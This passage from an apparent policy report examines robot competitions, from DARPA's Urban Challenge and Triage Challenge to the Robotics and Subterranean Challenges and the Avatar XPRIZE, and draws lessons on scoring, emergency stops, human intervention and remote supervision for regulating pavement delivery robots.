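By the same formula, a vehicle that fails on average once in 100 miles has a 97.5% chance of getting through a 2.5-mile gate, so a gate that short will rarely reveal the problem unless the organiser adds many obstacles.

### How MIT's car hit Cornell's

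Two finalists published a joint account of their accident, which is rare in a competition. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) reconstructs the collision from both cars' logs.

About four and a half hours into the race, Cornell's Skynet reached a junction with a one-way oval. Its software had drawn the lane by joining DARPA's GPS waypoints with straight lines, which cut off part of the sharp turn. Concrete barriers took up much of the remaining space, so small errors in the laser readings were enough to make the way ahead look blocked. Skynet braked several times, detected an obstacle that didn't exist, reversed towards the stop line and tried again.

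MIT's Talos came up behind Skynet and the DARPA crew following it. Talos should have queued behind the crew, but a mapping bug had made its lane 3 metres too wide, so it drove past them on the left. At the junction it planned a route around Skynet, which was standing still. Then Skynet moved off at 1.5 metres per second. Talos's software treated an object as moving only above 3 metres per second, because a moving sensor often makes walls and parked cars appear to drift. It therefore kept Skynet on its map as a fixed obstacle and did not predict where it would go. Skynet's software ignored Talos because Talos was outside the lane that Skynet had drawn for itself. Talos turned right to line up with its new lane, and the cars touched. Both went on to finish the race.

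A mixed course could reveal this accident but was a poor way to find its cause. Talos could drive around a stationary car, and earlier that day it had braked and swerved for a faster one, but it failed at a speed in between. A test that changed only the other car's speed, from zero to 1, 2, 3 and 5 metres per second, would very likely have found the problem in an afternoon. It would also have shown that difficulty doesn't always rise with the variable being tested, so a course with only a "slow" and a "fast" setting can miss the hardest setting. But no single-variable test would have produced Skynet's odd behaviour, which needed the waypoints, the barriers and the sensor errors together.

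DARPA's tests contributed to the crash. During DARPA's visit in June 2007, Talos's software briefly lost track of another car at a junction, and Talos went out of turn. In response, the team stopped trying to recognise vehicles and instead sorted objects into "static" and "moving", the scheme that later failed. Both teams had also tuned their cars to get into lane quickly, because heavy oncoming traffic in Area A left little time to hesitate. They kept this tuning on the one-way oval, where there was no oncoming traffic.

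People with stop buttons could not prevent the collision. Every robot had a chase car whose driver could pause it by radio. Officials paused Talos 0.4 seconds before contact, and it stopped 0.75 seconds after contact. Even at walking pace, a trained person watching one robot was about a second too late. For the delivery robot, this suggests that an employee watching ten robots will not prevent many collisions by pressing stop, and that the robot itself must leave enough room.

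### What the race showed about mixed traffic

Fletcher and colleagues list seven collisions or near misses between robots in six hours. Two were collisions, both involving Talos, and officials paused vehicles in at least five of the seven. One pause helped to create the danger, when officials stopped a car called Knight Rider just after it had changed lanes. They expected another robot, Ben, to pass on the left, but Ben had already begun to move into the same lane, where the stopped car blocked its way. Officials paused Ben in time to prevent a collision. An organiser should log the time and reason for each safety stop, because a stop changes the conditions for every other vehicle on the course.

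The human drivers' caution made the robots' job easier. Professional drivers supplied the traffic, and they told DARPA that having nobody to make eye contact with unnerved them, so they watched the robots' front wheels for clues. One chase driver mounted the kerb rather than pass in front of the paused robot Skynet, although there was room on the road. Ordinary motorists may be less careful. The final was also the first event in which so many full-size robots had to deal with each other, and DARPA added that difficulty on the same day as the full course and the full distance.

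The Urban Challenge had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. It took place in daylight and fine weather, and no vehicle went faster than about 30 mph. It also didn't test whether a person could take over from a failing system, because the rules banned drivers and remote control. So the lawmakers who wrote the first driverless-car laws a few years later couldn't use its results to judge any of these things.

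### RACER, the off-road successor

DARPA returned to open country in 2021 with RACER (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency). RACER was a research programme with military partners, so it had no public ranking. It aimed to produce driving software that could run on any suitably equipped vehicle, and ended around the turn of 2026. Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA's RACER Program Crosses Finish Line* reports eight experiments. In an army demonstration in October 2025, a robotic vehicle cleared a lane through a minefield at Fort Hood in Texas. A month later, soldiers used small RACER vehicles for long-range reconnaissance in a training battle at Fort Irwin in California.

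RACER removed GPS and the pre-planned route, both of which the earlier desert vehicles had relied on. The clearest published measurement is that its software adapts to new terrain in about a day, while older systems often took weeks. The article gives no speeds beyond "mission-relevant", no distances and no count of interventions. *Autonomous "Grand Challenge" program from DARPA reaching endpoint* (Daigle, 2026) adds that vehicles crossed complex terrain without human intervention in the final tests, but it gives no figures either. This may be enough for a military buyer who took part, but an outside regulator couldn't use it to set a limit.

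Adaptation time still matters to a regulator. If a company can retrain its robots for a new town overnight, the robots on the pavement may no longer be running the software that passed the test. An approval could require the robot to repeat a short, fixed set of crossings after each retraining.

### Keeping teams from gaming the course

Teams game a course when they raise their score without getting better at the task. The simplest way to do this is to rehearse. Under DARPA's *Rules* for 2004, teams received the waypoints only two hours before the start, but they knew the region, and DARPA's technical reviewers noted an effort to collect several terabytes of terrain data. In 2005 DARPA kept the two-hour limit and barred teams from the area around the route from late July, ten weeks before the race.

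For the 2007 Urban Challenge, DARPA gave teams a digital map of the streets a day or two ahead, but the list of checkpoints only five minutes before launch. Cornell's engineers used the map to draw artificial lanes by hand across open areas, such as car parks, so that their car, Skynet, could treat them as roads. A regulator needn't object to this kind of preparation if the company would do the same in service. The town could reveal whatever the company will know in daily operation, such as the street map and the position of the crossings, and hide what the company won't know, such as where a van is parked.

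Hidden courses are no longer hidden once teams have driven them, and teams can practise on published ones. MIT built a copy of DARPA's site-visit course to train on. That is fine for a gate, where the organiser wants everyone to learn the basics, but it makes the gate's results a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar streets. For the measurement itself, the organiser can publish the range of conditions and draw new cases on the day. Teams would know that cars will approach at 20 to 30 km/h from either side, but not the order or timing of the cars. One crossing should stay the same every year, so that the town can tell whether the robots have improved or the drawn cases were easier.

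A robot that gets enough attempts may pass a test by luck. If it has a 20% chance of getting through a difficult crossing by accident, ten attempts give it an 89% chance of at least one success. At the 2005 qualifying event, 23 of the 43 teams finished at least one run, but only five finished all three. A regulator should publish every attempt, not just the best.

If the judges count only dangerous crossings, a robot can also get a perfect score without judging any crossing itself, by calling its supervisor at every kerb. The organiser can cap the number of calls per delivery or deduct points for unnecessary ones, just as a contest in finding hidden objects has to penalise false reports.

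### What teams build for the test

Teams can follow every rule and still build for the contest. In the 1980s DARPA funded an Autonomous Land Vehicle, which covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds in an early public demonstration, about walking pace. *Challenges as catalysts* (Hind, van der Vlist and Kanderske, 2024) describes how pressure for further public demonstrations crowded out work on combining vision with planning. DARPA closed the project in 1988 amid complaints of a "demo-driven" culture.

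Hind and colleagues studied the yearly contests that Waymo, Google's sister company for driverless cars, began in 2020. Waymo supplies recorded data from its vehicles, sets the tasks and ranks entries by metrics such as average precision, which is higher when an entry finds more objects with fewer false alarms. The researchers argue that such contests have become an organising principle of AI development, bringing data, computing power and skilled outsiders together around problems the host has chosen and encouraging small, measurable gains on them. Their evidence, from two workshops and a close reading of the contests' platforms and documents, makes this influence plausible but can't show what the same researchers would have built without the contests.

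The Urban Challenge supports the same conclusion. McBride and colleagues noted that DARPA had explicitly left out richly annotated road maps and communication between vehicles, and thought that both would have led to earlier solutions to common types of crash. Fletcher and colleagues also recommended them after the collision.

A town that wants robots to cope with wet, unsignalled crossings should give those crossings a large share of the points. If it scores average delivery time on dry pavements, it will probably get faster robots and learn little about the crossings.

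## Scoring human control: the DARPA Triage Challenge

Scoring also affects how much teams rely on people. If steering a robot by hand carries no penalty, a team will do it whenever it is quicker, and the judges will learn little about what the robots can do alone. DARPA penalised human control in its Triage Challenge, which began in November 2023 and ended on 13 November 2026.

Triage means sorting casualties by how urgently they need care. The contest recreates the first minutes after a disaster or an attack, when a few medics face more injured people than they can examine. Drones and ground robots search the site for casualties and assess them from a distance with cameras, radar and microphones. They may not touch anybody or move rubble. Manikins and actors in make-up play the casualties, and the judges know each casualty's condition, so they can check the robots' reports.

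### Who may do what

In its final rules, dated 1 August 2026, DARPA divides the work into two functions, assessment and navigation. Assessment covers finding people, detecting their injuries and deciding how urgent each case is. The crew may not take part in it on any course. An operator may not mark a suspicious area on an image, take a photo, or confirm or reject a category that the software proposes. Even level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's list, where the computer acts once a person approves, would break this rule. Navigation covers planning routes and pointing sensors, and may be partly manual.

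The robots send their findings to the team's base station, a computer that passes them to DARPA for automatic scoring. The supervisor may not submit reports by hand. Otherwise, a supervisor who saw an injured person on the live video could type in the location, and the score would partly measure the supervisor's ability to spot casualties. To help enforce the ban, DARPA allows only the supervisor to use the base station and requires its display to appear at DARPA's command post too. DARPA also lets the crew at the gates see where the software has located casualties but not what it concluded about them. If anyone there describes the course or the casualties over the radio, the team loses the run.

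| Role | May | May not |
|---|---|---|
| Human supervisor (one per base station, at most two) | Watch all the robots, steer them, stop them and restart them after an emergency stop | Submit a report by hand |
| Operator | Steer one robot and stop it | Use the base station |
| Safety officer | Stop a robot, or land a drone that puts people in immediate danger | Steer for any other purpose on the course, or restart a stopped robot |
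| Other crew | Launch and repair robots and change batteries | Communicate with the robots or see casualty reports at the gates |

DARPA used a human supervisor in its earlier Subterranean Challenge. In the Triage Challenge, a crew of six may operate up to ten robots in runs with medics, and nobody may change roles once a run has started.

The rules make stopping a robot easier than restarting it. A safety officer can press stop without asking anyone, but only the supervisor may authorise and carry out the restart. If a safety officer lands a drone on the course, it stays on the ground until the run ends, so the team loses the use of it even if the landing was unnecessary. The town could adopt the stop and restart rules for its delivery robots by letting any employee at the kerb stop one and requiring a trained supervisor to restart it.

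DARPA measures manual control by timing how long people are at the controls. Operators' hand controllers lie on a table, and touching the table or anything on it starts the clock. The clock also runs while a team member is inside a no-go zone 4 feet (1.2 metres) wide around the supervisor's base station, and each entry adds at least one second. An official can apply this rule by watching the crew, without having to trust the team's software logs. But the rule measures where people are, which doesn't always match what they are doing. A supervisor who steps into the zone to read a small label adds manual time without sending a command, while one who watches the screen from just outside it for the whole run adds none. "Autonomous" in this contest therefore means that nobody is at the controls, and a run can count as fully autonomous while several people watch it closely.

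### Three ways to stop a robot

DARPA requires three tiers of emergency stop. Tier 1 is the team's own wireless stop. When it is triggered, a ground robot must come to a standstill within 30 seconds and stay there until an operator takes manual control. A drone must hover or fly back to its launch point. DARPA advises teams to have small drones that enter buildings land on the spot if they lose contact, because a drone that tries to fly home from indoors is likely to crash. The safe response to a fault therefore depends on where the machine is, as it does for a delivery robot on the pavement or in the road.

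DARPA officials control the Tier 2 stop and use it if the team doesn't act. It is required for ground robots and optional for drones. It pauses the machine without cutting the power, so that a four-legged robot doesn't fall over. Tier 3 is a red button on every machine heavier than 10 kg, and pressing it must stop the machine within 5 seconds. Only ground robots need the button, since drones may weigh no more than 9 kg. A team that can't demonstrate its emergency stops is not allowed to compete.

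None of these stops can reliably protect a casualty from a fast robot nearby. Ground robots must stay at least 2 metres from casualties and may travel at up to 5 metres per second, so a robot at top speed would cover that distance in 0.4 seconds. In the MIT–Cornell collision, a trained official watching a single car was about a second too late. The robot's software has to keep the distance, and the stop buttons mainly limit what happens after a mistake. DARPA sets the minimum distance for drones by weight, from 1 metre for those under 175 grams to 10 metres for those over 5 kg.

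A collision with a casualty ends the run immediately. If a robot only comes too close, officials stop it and may then let the run continue if the team can safely correct the problem. A robot that leaves the permitted area is out of the run, but the others can continue. None of the scoring formulas deducts points for a collision, so a team loses only the chance to score in the rest of the run, and one that hits a casualty in the last minute could lose very little. A regulator should publish collisions separately, because a team could score well despite one.

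### Four gates, then runs with medics

The final had two stages. The first consisted of four gates, each testing one part of the job.

| Gate | Task | What earns points | Minimum for a prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find and locate casualties in 15 minutes | Early finds, minus a deduction for false reports | 60% of casualties found, with autonomous navigation at least 60% of the time |
| 2 | Sort casualties at known positions by urgency in 5 minutes | Early correct answers, minus a deduction for wrong ones | 60% correct |
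| 3 | Detect injuries, judge alertness and set the order of evacuation | Share of correct answers, averaged over the three tasks | 60% of evacuation priorities correct |
| 4 | Estimate heart rate and breathing rate | Share within 5 heartbeats or 3 breaths per minute of the true value | Both rates correct for three casualties |

Teams receive the positions at Gate 2, so a poor search does not distort the measurement of triage. At Gates 2 to 4, a team may carry its sensors through the course by hand, which tests the assessment software without any robot. Such a result would show a regulator whether the software can recognise severe bleeding, but not whether a robot could safely get close enough to see it.

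The four best teams at the gates went on to the joint runs with medics if they had navigated autonomously for at least 60% of each run through Gates 1 to 3. DARPA's public web page *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* describes this condition as passing the gates "at full autonomy", which greatly overstates what the robots had to do alone.

The score at Gate 1 rewards speed as well as accuracy:

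score = 100 × the sum, over all intervals, of (L − 0.5 × K) ÷ (C × T)

DARPA divides the run into T intervals of 5 seconds. For each interval, L is the number of casualties found so far and K is the number of false reports so far. C is the total number of casualties. DARPA counts a negative result as zero and rounds the score to a whole number.

Suppose there are 10 casualties in a 15-minute run. At minute five, the robots report six of them correctly, send two false reports, and then report nothing more. The run has 180 intervals, and the sum stays at zero for the first 60. In each of the remaining 120, the robots earn 6 − 0.5 × 2 = 5, for a total of 600. The highest possible sum is 10 × 180 = 1,800, so the score is 33.

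Without the two false reports, the score would have been 40. A false report therefore takes away half as many points as a find at the same moment adds, so on average a team gains by reporting anything that has more than a one-in-three chance of being a casualty. To discourage guessing, DARPA limits the number of reports and doesn't tell the teams the limit. The formula also gives 33 to a team whose robots find all ten casualties at minute ten with no false reports. That team finds four more people than the team with two false reports, but five minutes later. Medics might well prefer one result to the other, so a regulator would want to see the number of casualties found over time.

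In the joint runs, a team's drones enter the site first, and the medics and ground robots follow ten minutes later. From then on, the condition of the simulated casualties changes. Each one with a life-threatening injury has a set time after which treatment is too late. The medics see the casualties' locations and urgency on a phone and decide whom to treat. The scoring uses five metrics worth a total of 100 points.

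| Metric | Weight |
|---|---|
| Severely injured casualties whom medics treat in time | 20% |
| Fast and accurate location | 25% |
| Fast and accurate first triage | 25% |
| Correct evacuation priorities | 15% |
| Correct choice of casualties for the first evacuation vehicles | 15% |

A team earns 15 more points if its robots operate autonomously for at least 60% of the run. Treating every severely injured casualty in time is worth 20 points, so the bonus is worth as much as treating three-quarters of them. Suppose 12 casualties would otherwise die. A team that steers by hand for 41% of the run and whose medics treat all 12 would tie with a team that steers for 39% and whose medics treat three, if the teams do equally well on everything else.

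### Human control in 2024 and 2025

DARPA changed its approach to manual control every year. In the first event, in 2024, robots could come within 1 metre of casualties and didn't have to report their location. DARPA's *Challenge Event 1* announced that full autonomy would be required the following year, which implies that teams could still steer by hand in 2024. Software already did the assessment, with the teams' algorithms processing the sensor data autonomously, according to DARPA (2024).

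DARPA's *Systems Competition* reports that teams in the second event had to operate with full autonomy and locate the casualties accurately. The scoring table didn't include human control because teams weren't supposed to use it. Judges added or subtracted points for each fact in a report, for example adding 4 points for a correct answer on severe bleeding and subtracting 2 for a wrong one. With only two possible answers, a random guess would earn one point on average.

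In 2026 DARPA allowed manual steering again, but limited its use at the gates and withheld the bonus from teams that used it in the joint runs. The terrain is a plausible reason. The 2026 courses could include multi-storey buildings, rubble and woods, and the robots had to work around medics. DARPA (2025) had first tried this combination in a special event the year before. So the looser rule doesn't show that the robots had become less capable.

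The 2025 ban on steering makes it easier for a regulator to interpret differences in a team's scores. DART, the Drone-Assisted Rapid Triage Team from the research organisation Battelle, won that year with 728 points, scoring 536 on one course and 192 on the other, where it came fourth. Because nobody was steering, a regulator could attribute that gap to the conditions and the machines rather than to a tired or clumsy pilot. The 2026 rule is closer to how a rescue service would probably use the robots, but scores under it also depend on the pilots' skill.

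Scores from different years are not comparable. DART won in 2024 with 92.5 points, which matches the average of the best two of its three runs listed in DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events*. The 2025 total had no fixed maximum, and a joint run in 2026 could earn at most 115.

### The final of November 2026

Fourteen teams entered the final, according to *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous* (Tucker, 2026). It was held from 5 to 13 November at Disaster City, a training centre for emergency services in College Station, Texas. RoboScout, the University of Maryland team, won the $1.5 million grand prize. It combined drones with three four-legged robots that searched buildings and looked under cars. DART, which had won both earlier events using only drones, came second and received $500,000.

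The most detailed results come from the technology site Ars Technica. The Argentine news site Infobae and UA.News' *У США університетська команда виграла $1,5 млн у конкурсі оборонного агентства* both relay its report. The semi-final had two 25-minute scenarios, a tornado at an open-air market by day and an attack on a military base by night. The market had 54 casualties, some in cellars and cars. RoboScout and its two medics found everyone, while a baseline group of medics without robots found about half. According to UA.News, the team also identified three casualties who seemed stable at first but were getting worse from internal bleeding.

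The difference between half and all is large, and a comparison with a baseline is far more useful to a regulator than a ranking. It shows the combined effect of the robots, the software, up to six crew members and a ten-minute head start for the drones. Before attributing the gain to any one of these, a regulator would need to know whether the medics working alone also waited ten minutes, how often they ran the course, and whether they had the same training. The comparison also doesn't show whether autonomy helped. To test that, DARPA would have needed a third group in which pilots steered the same robots throughout, and perhaps a fourth in which nobody steered.

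Herschbach reports that DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, told the teams after the final that they had "decisively proven" the superiority of human-machine teams. The baseline supports this claim in comparison with medics without robots, but not in comparison with robots that work with the same medics but without pilots. According to UA.News, the programme manager, Jeremy Pamplin, cautioned that the teams still need to check their models on data from real trauma patients, because they trained them mostly in simulations.

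### What the bonus measures

Both secondhand accounts of the Ars Technica report put RoboScout's manual control at almost 40% of each run, and Infobae adds that this was just inside the limit for the bonus. In a 25-minute run, a team can use up to ten minutes of manual control without losing the bonus, but loses 15 points if it goes over. A team that wants to win should therefore use manual control wherever a pilot is quicker than the software, up to the ten-minute limit.

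The drones' head start over the medics was also exactly ten minutes. A team could steer its drones by hand until the medics came in, then step back from the table and collect the bonus. There is no evidence that RoboScout did this. But if its share was close to 40% both in daylight at a market and at night on a military base, the team was probably timing its manual control to suit the scoring as well as responding to difficulties.

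The 40% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much control the robots needed. UA.News notes that RoboScout's systems can operate autonomously, so they may have needed less. They may also have needed more, if the pilots wanted to steer for longer but accepted a slower search to keep the bonus. If the limit had been 30%, the team might well have reported almost 30%.

A bigger problem is that the bonus, like NIST's share of mission time, counts every minute of manual control equally. Suppose one operator steers a robot dog across an empty car park for eight minutes because it walks faster that way. Another takes control of a drone five times, for two seconds each, because it is descending towards a casualty. The first operator has used 32% of a 25-minute run and the second less than 1%. By this measure, the second team's drone is almost fully autonomous, although it would have come down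 on five people without the operator. A regulator needs to know how critical each intervention was, meaning how bad the outcome would have been without it and how little time the person had to prevent it.

The clock could discourage people from stepping in. Under DARPA's rules, anyone who reaches for a controller on the table uses up manual time, even when the reason is safety. A supervisor whose team has used 39% of the run as manual time has 15 seconds of it left. If a drone starts to drift, that supervisor has a reason to wait and see whether it recovers. DARPA limits the danger by requiring teams to correct unsafe behaviour and by giving officials their own stop for ground robots, but no official would be standing by on an ordinary pavement.

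The bonus suits DARPA's aim of robots that work mostly without people, because a large reward for meeting a simple threshold pushes teams in that direction. The threshold is also easy to apply and hard to dispute. DARPA could remove the sharp cutoff by awarding the bonus in proportion, so that a fully autonomous run earned 15 points and a 25-minute run lost 0.6 points for each minute of manual control. Teams would then have a reason to cut every minute of manual control, but they would still lose the same number of points per second for using it in the empty car park as for using it on the falling drone.

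### What to log instead

A regulator needs a record of each intervention. It should give the start and end times, the robot involved, and whether the robot asked for help, the operator noticed the problem, or an official ordered the stop. It should also state whether the operator advised, steered or stopped the robot, along with the robot's speed and its distance from the nearest person. Judges can then grade the intervention by what would probably have happened without it.

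| Grade | Without the person, the robot would have | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | done the same thing more slowly | An operator steers a robot dog across an open car park |
| 1 | stopped and waited safely | A robot can't find a way up the stairs |
| 2 | broken a rule without endangering anyone | A drone drifts out of the permitted area over an empty field |
| 3 | hit or endangered somebody | A drone descends towards a casualty |

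With these grades, the first team in the example has one grade 0 intervention and the second has five grade 3 interventions. A person on call may be enough for a robot whose interventions are all grade 0 or 1. Even one grade 3 intervention is a warning, because the person acted in time but may not do so again.

It is hard to estimate what would have happened without the intervention. Judges could feed the robot's recorded sensor data back into its software without the human command to see what it would have done next. This works well for the first second or two. After that, the recording no longer matches what the robot would have encountered, since an actor might have stepped aside, for example. For serious cases, the organiser can restage the scene with a dummy. Teams shouldn't grade their own interventions, because each has an incentive to choose grade 0. DARPA already has some of the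 data needed, because teams must mirror their displays to the command post and each robot must report its position at least once a second.

A log of interventions also doesn't show when somebody should have stepped in and didn't. The judges can record these occasions from video, but staging faults is more reliable. The town's blurred-camera test would do this for the delivery robots, provided that the supervisor can't predict when the fault will occur. The town should repeat the test over a full shift, because a supervisor who catches the fault in the first ten minutes may miss it in the fourth hour.

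On runs meant to measure how much supervision robots need, the town should award no points for avoiding interventions. Supervisors would then have no reason to avoid stepping in, and the town could record how often they did so and why. If it also wants to reward robots that need less help, it can do so on separate runs and publish the two sets of results side by side.

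## Testing remote supervision over poor communications

The town's supervisor will probably sit in an office and see the delivery robots only through a radio link. Many oversight rules assume that a remote supervisor can see a problem and act in time. But a two-way link, like the one California required in 2018 for test cars with nobody on board, can still be too slow to prevent an accident.

Organisers have tested remote supervision in different ways. DARPA throttled the link between operators and robots in its Robotics Challenge, and in the later Subterranean Challenge it allowed each team only one supervisor for all its robots. The XPRIZE Foundation, a US organisation that runs innovation prizes, had judges operate robots after less than an hour of training.

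### Eight tasks over a dial-up line

DARPA held the Robotics Challenge finals in Pomona, California, in June 2015, with the nuclear accident at Fukushima in mind. Each of the 23 teams had an hour to get its robot through eight tasks worth a point each: drive a utility vehicle, get out of it, go through a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. The operators sat in garages hundreds of metres from the course, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Robotics Challenge*, and had to rely on data from the robot's sensors.

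DARPA kept a 9,600-baud line (roughly 9,600 bits per second) open at all times and repeatedly interrupted a faster connection. At 9,600 baud, a 100-kilobyte photograph takes about 83 seconds to arrive, while the angles of a robot's 30 joints, at two bytes each, take a twentieth of a second. Operators could therefore always know the robot's posture, but they rarely saw its surroundings when the faster connection was down.

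Many teams got round this by drawing a "ghost" of the robot in its current posture, based on the latest joint angles, on top of the last good picture or 3D scan. On the valve task, operators from IHMC, a Florida research institute, placed a virtual valve in an old scan and had the robot move its hand relative to that, so they needed very few new images. Boston Engineering (2022), the company DARPA chose to lead an independent evaluation of how the people and robots worked together, found the technique effective but expected it to work less well where the surroundings change. On a road, the town's supervisor might see a ghost robot on a ten-second-old picture of an empty crossing, which would look safe even if someone had since stepped onto it.

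The method sometimes failed even on DARPA's static course. When a robot's estimate of its own position had drifted, it completed the gripping motion with the valve beside its hand.

Only three of the 23 teams in the DARPA Robotics Challenge completed all eight tasks, according to Crowe's *Why So Many Robots Struggled with the DARPA Challenge* (2015). Nineteen teams scored at least one point and 10 scored more than half of the points, according to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy*.

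### What the operators got wrong

*Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Norton, Ober and colleagues, 2017) describes how evaluators watched all 23 teams on the course and 20 of them in their control rooms. The evaluators recorded attempts, times, falls and other serious incidents, then compared these with how each team controlled its robot.

DARPA had degraded the link to encourage autonomy, but the evaluators found little correlation between a team's autonomy and its performance. Some successful teams adapted their operators' work to the data limits, and others ignored the limits. In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, who competed in the finals as Team WPI-CMU, offer an explanation. They think teams made up for weak perception and autonomy by relying too heavily on the operator and on the line that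 never went down.

An organiser who wants to test fallback has to cut the link completely. DARPA did so only by accident. Atkeson's team lost all contact for at least six minutes in front of the stairs, in a zone where the link should have been good, and the clock kept running. CHIMP, a robot from Carnegie Mellon University, crashed its car on a day when, as Atkeson's team understood it, it had lost contact while driving. The team thought the robot could easily have stopped by itself. A road regulator can probably learn more from these two failures than from the scores, because nobody had prepared for them.

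Atkeson and colleagues also asked the teams to report what had gone wrong. All of the top six teams had made a major operator error that led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task, even though their operators had practised for months on copies of the course. The reports were voluntary, but a team has little reason to invent a mistake by its own operator. The researchers found no robot that fell because it moved too fast, but operators made mistakes as they hurried to finish within the hour.

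One of the six was NimbRo, from the University of Bonn. Its operators triggered the wrong motion in the second run, and *NimbRo Rescue* (2018) reports that their interface had no protection against dangerous commands. Crowe reports that nine people controlled the robot during different tasks. Boston Engineering advises teams to use fewer operators, or to divide the work by function so that the person in control keeps an overview. A rule that only requires more control-room staff may not improve safety.

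### Machines that give the operator time

If people had to set a fallen robot back on its feet, the team lost ten minutes, according to Popular Science's *For Autonomous Robots, The School of Hard Knocks Is In Session*. The evaluators compared robots that could stand or roll on a stable base with robots that had to keep their balance. The table gives averages, with the number of recorded performances in brackets.

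| | Stable base | Balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts at the door | 2.1% (28) | 20.3% (74) |
| Falls per attempt when moving | 2.4% (105) | 10.3% (149) |
| Falls per attempt when handling objects | 0% (63) | 6.7% (119) |

The sample was small, and the teams differed in much besides balance. Of the seven teams with a stable base, five scored highly and two scored nothing. Still, it makes sense that a stable base would help, because the operator has time to think if the robot stays upright after bumping into a door frame, but not if it topples in half a second, however good the communications link is.

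Software can create some of that time. The controller on Atkeson's team's two-legged Atlas robot estimated when the robot was about to push itself over, then froze it and left the remote operator to sort out the problem. *No Falls, No Resets*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, describes this as the team's strategy for avoiding physical rescues. The team also put cameras on the robot's knees so that the operator could check each foot. Theirs was the only Atlas that didn't fall in the finals. For the town, this is a strong argument for requiring the robot to detect trouble, stop on the pavement and call, because that doesn't depend on a person noticing first.

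Letting the operator watch a simulation of a movement before the robot made it was the only interface feature the evaluators compared that produced a statistically significant difference. Well-trained teams that simulated movements first were more than 2.5 times as successful at completing tasks as teams that didn't. Among teams with good control techniques, those that simulated first completed more tasks but also had more incidents.

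The evaluators had predicted the scores from what they learned at the 2013 trials, and they were right to within one point for 71% of the teams. The teams' predictions of their own scores were right for 45%, and random guesses would have been right for 31%. If the result holds elsewhere, an authority could learn a lot by inspecting a company's control room and training records before any robot moves.

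Unlike remote staff in a real town, the operators knew the dimensions of nearly everything on the course. They even learned the day before whether the surprise task would be a lever or a plug. The lever took 5 minutes 36 seconds on average, and 14.3% of attempts involved a serious incident other than a fall or reset. The plug took 11 minutes 25 seconds on average, with such incidents in 29.6% of attempts. If a robot dropped the plug, its team gave up.

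### One supervisor for a team of robots

In DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, teams sent robots into tunnels, underground city structures and caves, where rock and concrete block radio signals. Teams scored by finding objects and reporting each one's type and its position to within 5 metres. They could send in any number of robots but no people. *UAVs Beneath the Surface* (2022) reports that only one person could command the robots or see their data during the run. DARPA set this limit to minimise human intervention and push teams towards autonomy, according to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022).

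Supervisors spent part of their effort on the communications network. In one run of the Urban Circuit, an earlier round of the contest, a team called CTU-CRAS-NORLAB had a robot that didn't know its position on DARPA's map, so about 40 minutes in, the supervisor steered it by joystick to a place where it could relay signals for the others. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (2021) reports that in another run, a brief power cut severed the supervisor's connection to most of the robots and blanked half of the base station's display, but the robots and relays ran on batteries and carried on. The same team sent a tracked robot down a flight of stairs after the supervisor had only confirmed that it could go, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's list.

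*CERBERUS* (2022), an account of the eventual winner's earlier rounds, shows how quickly one robot can use up a supervisor's attention. A bug kept triggering commands for a walking robot to return home when it should have kept exploring. From about minute 38 the supervisor had to correct it more and more often, and at minute 54 the supervisor gave up on autonomous exploration and set every waypoint by hand. A rule about the number of robots per person should therefore assume that at least one of them will malfunction.

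CERBERUS finished sixth of eleven teams in the Tunnel Circuit and fifth of ten in the Urban Circuit, then won the final in September 2021. In the early rounds its supervisor worked with several computers, but for the final the team used one computer for all the robots, maps and reports. That probably helped, but the team changed other things too.

The clearest figures on human help in the final come from another team, MARBLE. In its prize run it scored 18 objects, and its supervisor intervened by hand five times. The supervisor reported seven of the 18, or 39% of the score, from the robots' video, according to *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023). Such reports would break the Triage Challenge's rules. The team also found the radio conditions better than it had expected and took advantage of them. Its score therefore shows what one person can add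 over a fairly good link, and would very likely have been lower over a poor one.

The physical final was also limited as evidence because it ranked teams on one scored run each. A supervisor having a bad hour or a robot getting stuck early could decide the result. DARPA also ran a virtual final in simulated caves and averaged each team's score over many runs. This gave a much steadier measure of the software, but it did not test human oversight because no supervisor took part.

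*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) describes a later experiment that came closer to what a regulator needs. It consisted of 16 search missions modelled on the contest, some with operators and some with the robots working alone. In one mission without an operator, a robot dog got into a situation where an operator would normally have stepped in. Such runs show what happens when nobody intervenes, which judges can only estimate from a log of interventions. Operators also described letting robots try a difficult stretch alone before helping. One wanted the display to mark dangerous areas, since an operator can't steer a robot away from a hazard that isn't on the screen.

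### Strangers at the controls

The operators in both DARPA contests belonged to the teams, but a delivery company will hire people who have never seen its machines. The ANA Avatar XPRIZE, which ran from 2018 to 2022, tested robots with operators who were new to them. Teams built robots that a person could control from another place as if physically there, and only judges could operate them in the scored runs. *Analysis and Perspectives on the ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition* (Hauser, Watson and colleagues, 2024) reports that a team had 45 to 60 minutes to train a judge and then could only watch.

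Seventeen teams came to the final in Long Beach, California, in November 2022. The course had ten tasks, including walking or rolling through a narrow passage, picking out the heavier of several canisters, undoing a bolt with a drill and finding a rough rock by touch. A robot had 25 minutes, and the first failed task ended its run. Four teams completed the course, in a total of six of the 28 runs. NimbRo won with a time of 5 minutes 50 seconds.

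The group that had assigned nine people to one robot in 2015 won in 2022 with a near-novice at the controls. The later robot had easier conditions, with a flat floor, a good network and no stairs to climb, but its design clearly helped. The operator moved a copy of the robot's arms and the robot made the same movements, so there was almost nothing to memorise. When the robot reversed, the view from its rear camera appeared automatically. Another team's robot crashed badly when it backed over a rock that such a camera might have revealed.

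Hauser and colleagues thought that the quality of the training distinguished the very best teams. Many of these researchers took part as team members, judges or organisers, so they aren't independent, but this is the contest's most useful finding for a regulator. A company could train operators of the same robot well or badly in an hour, and an approval that describes only the robot wouldn't account for the difference.

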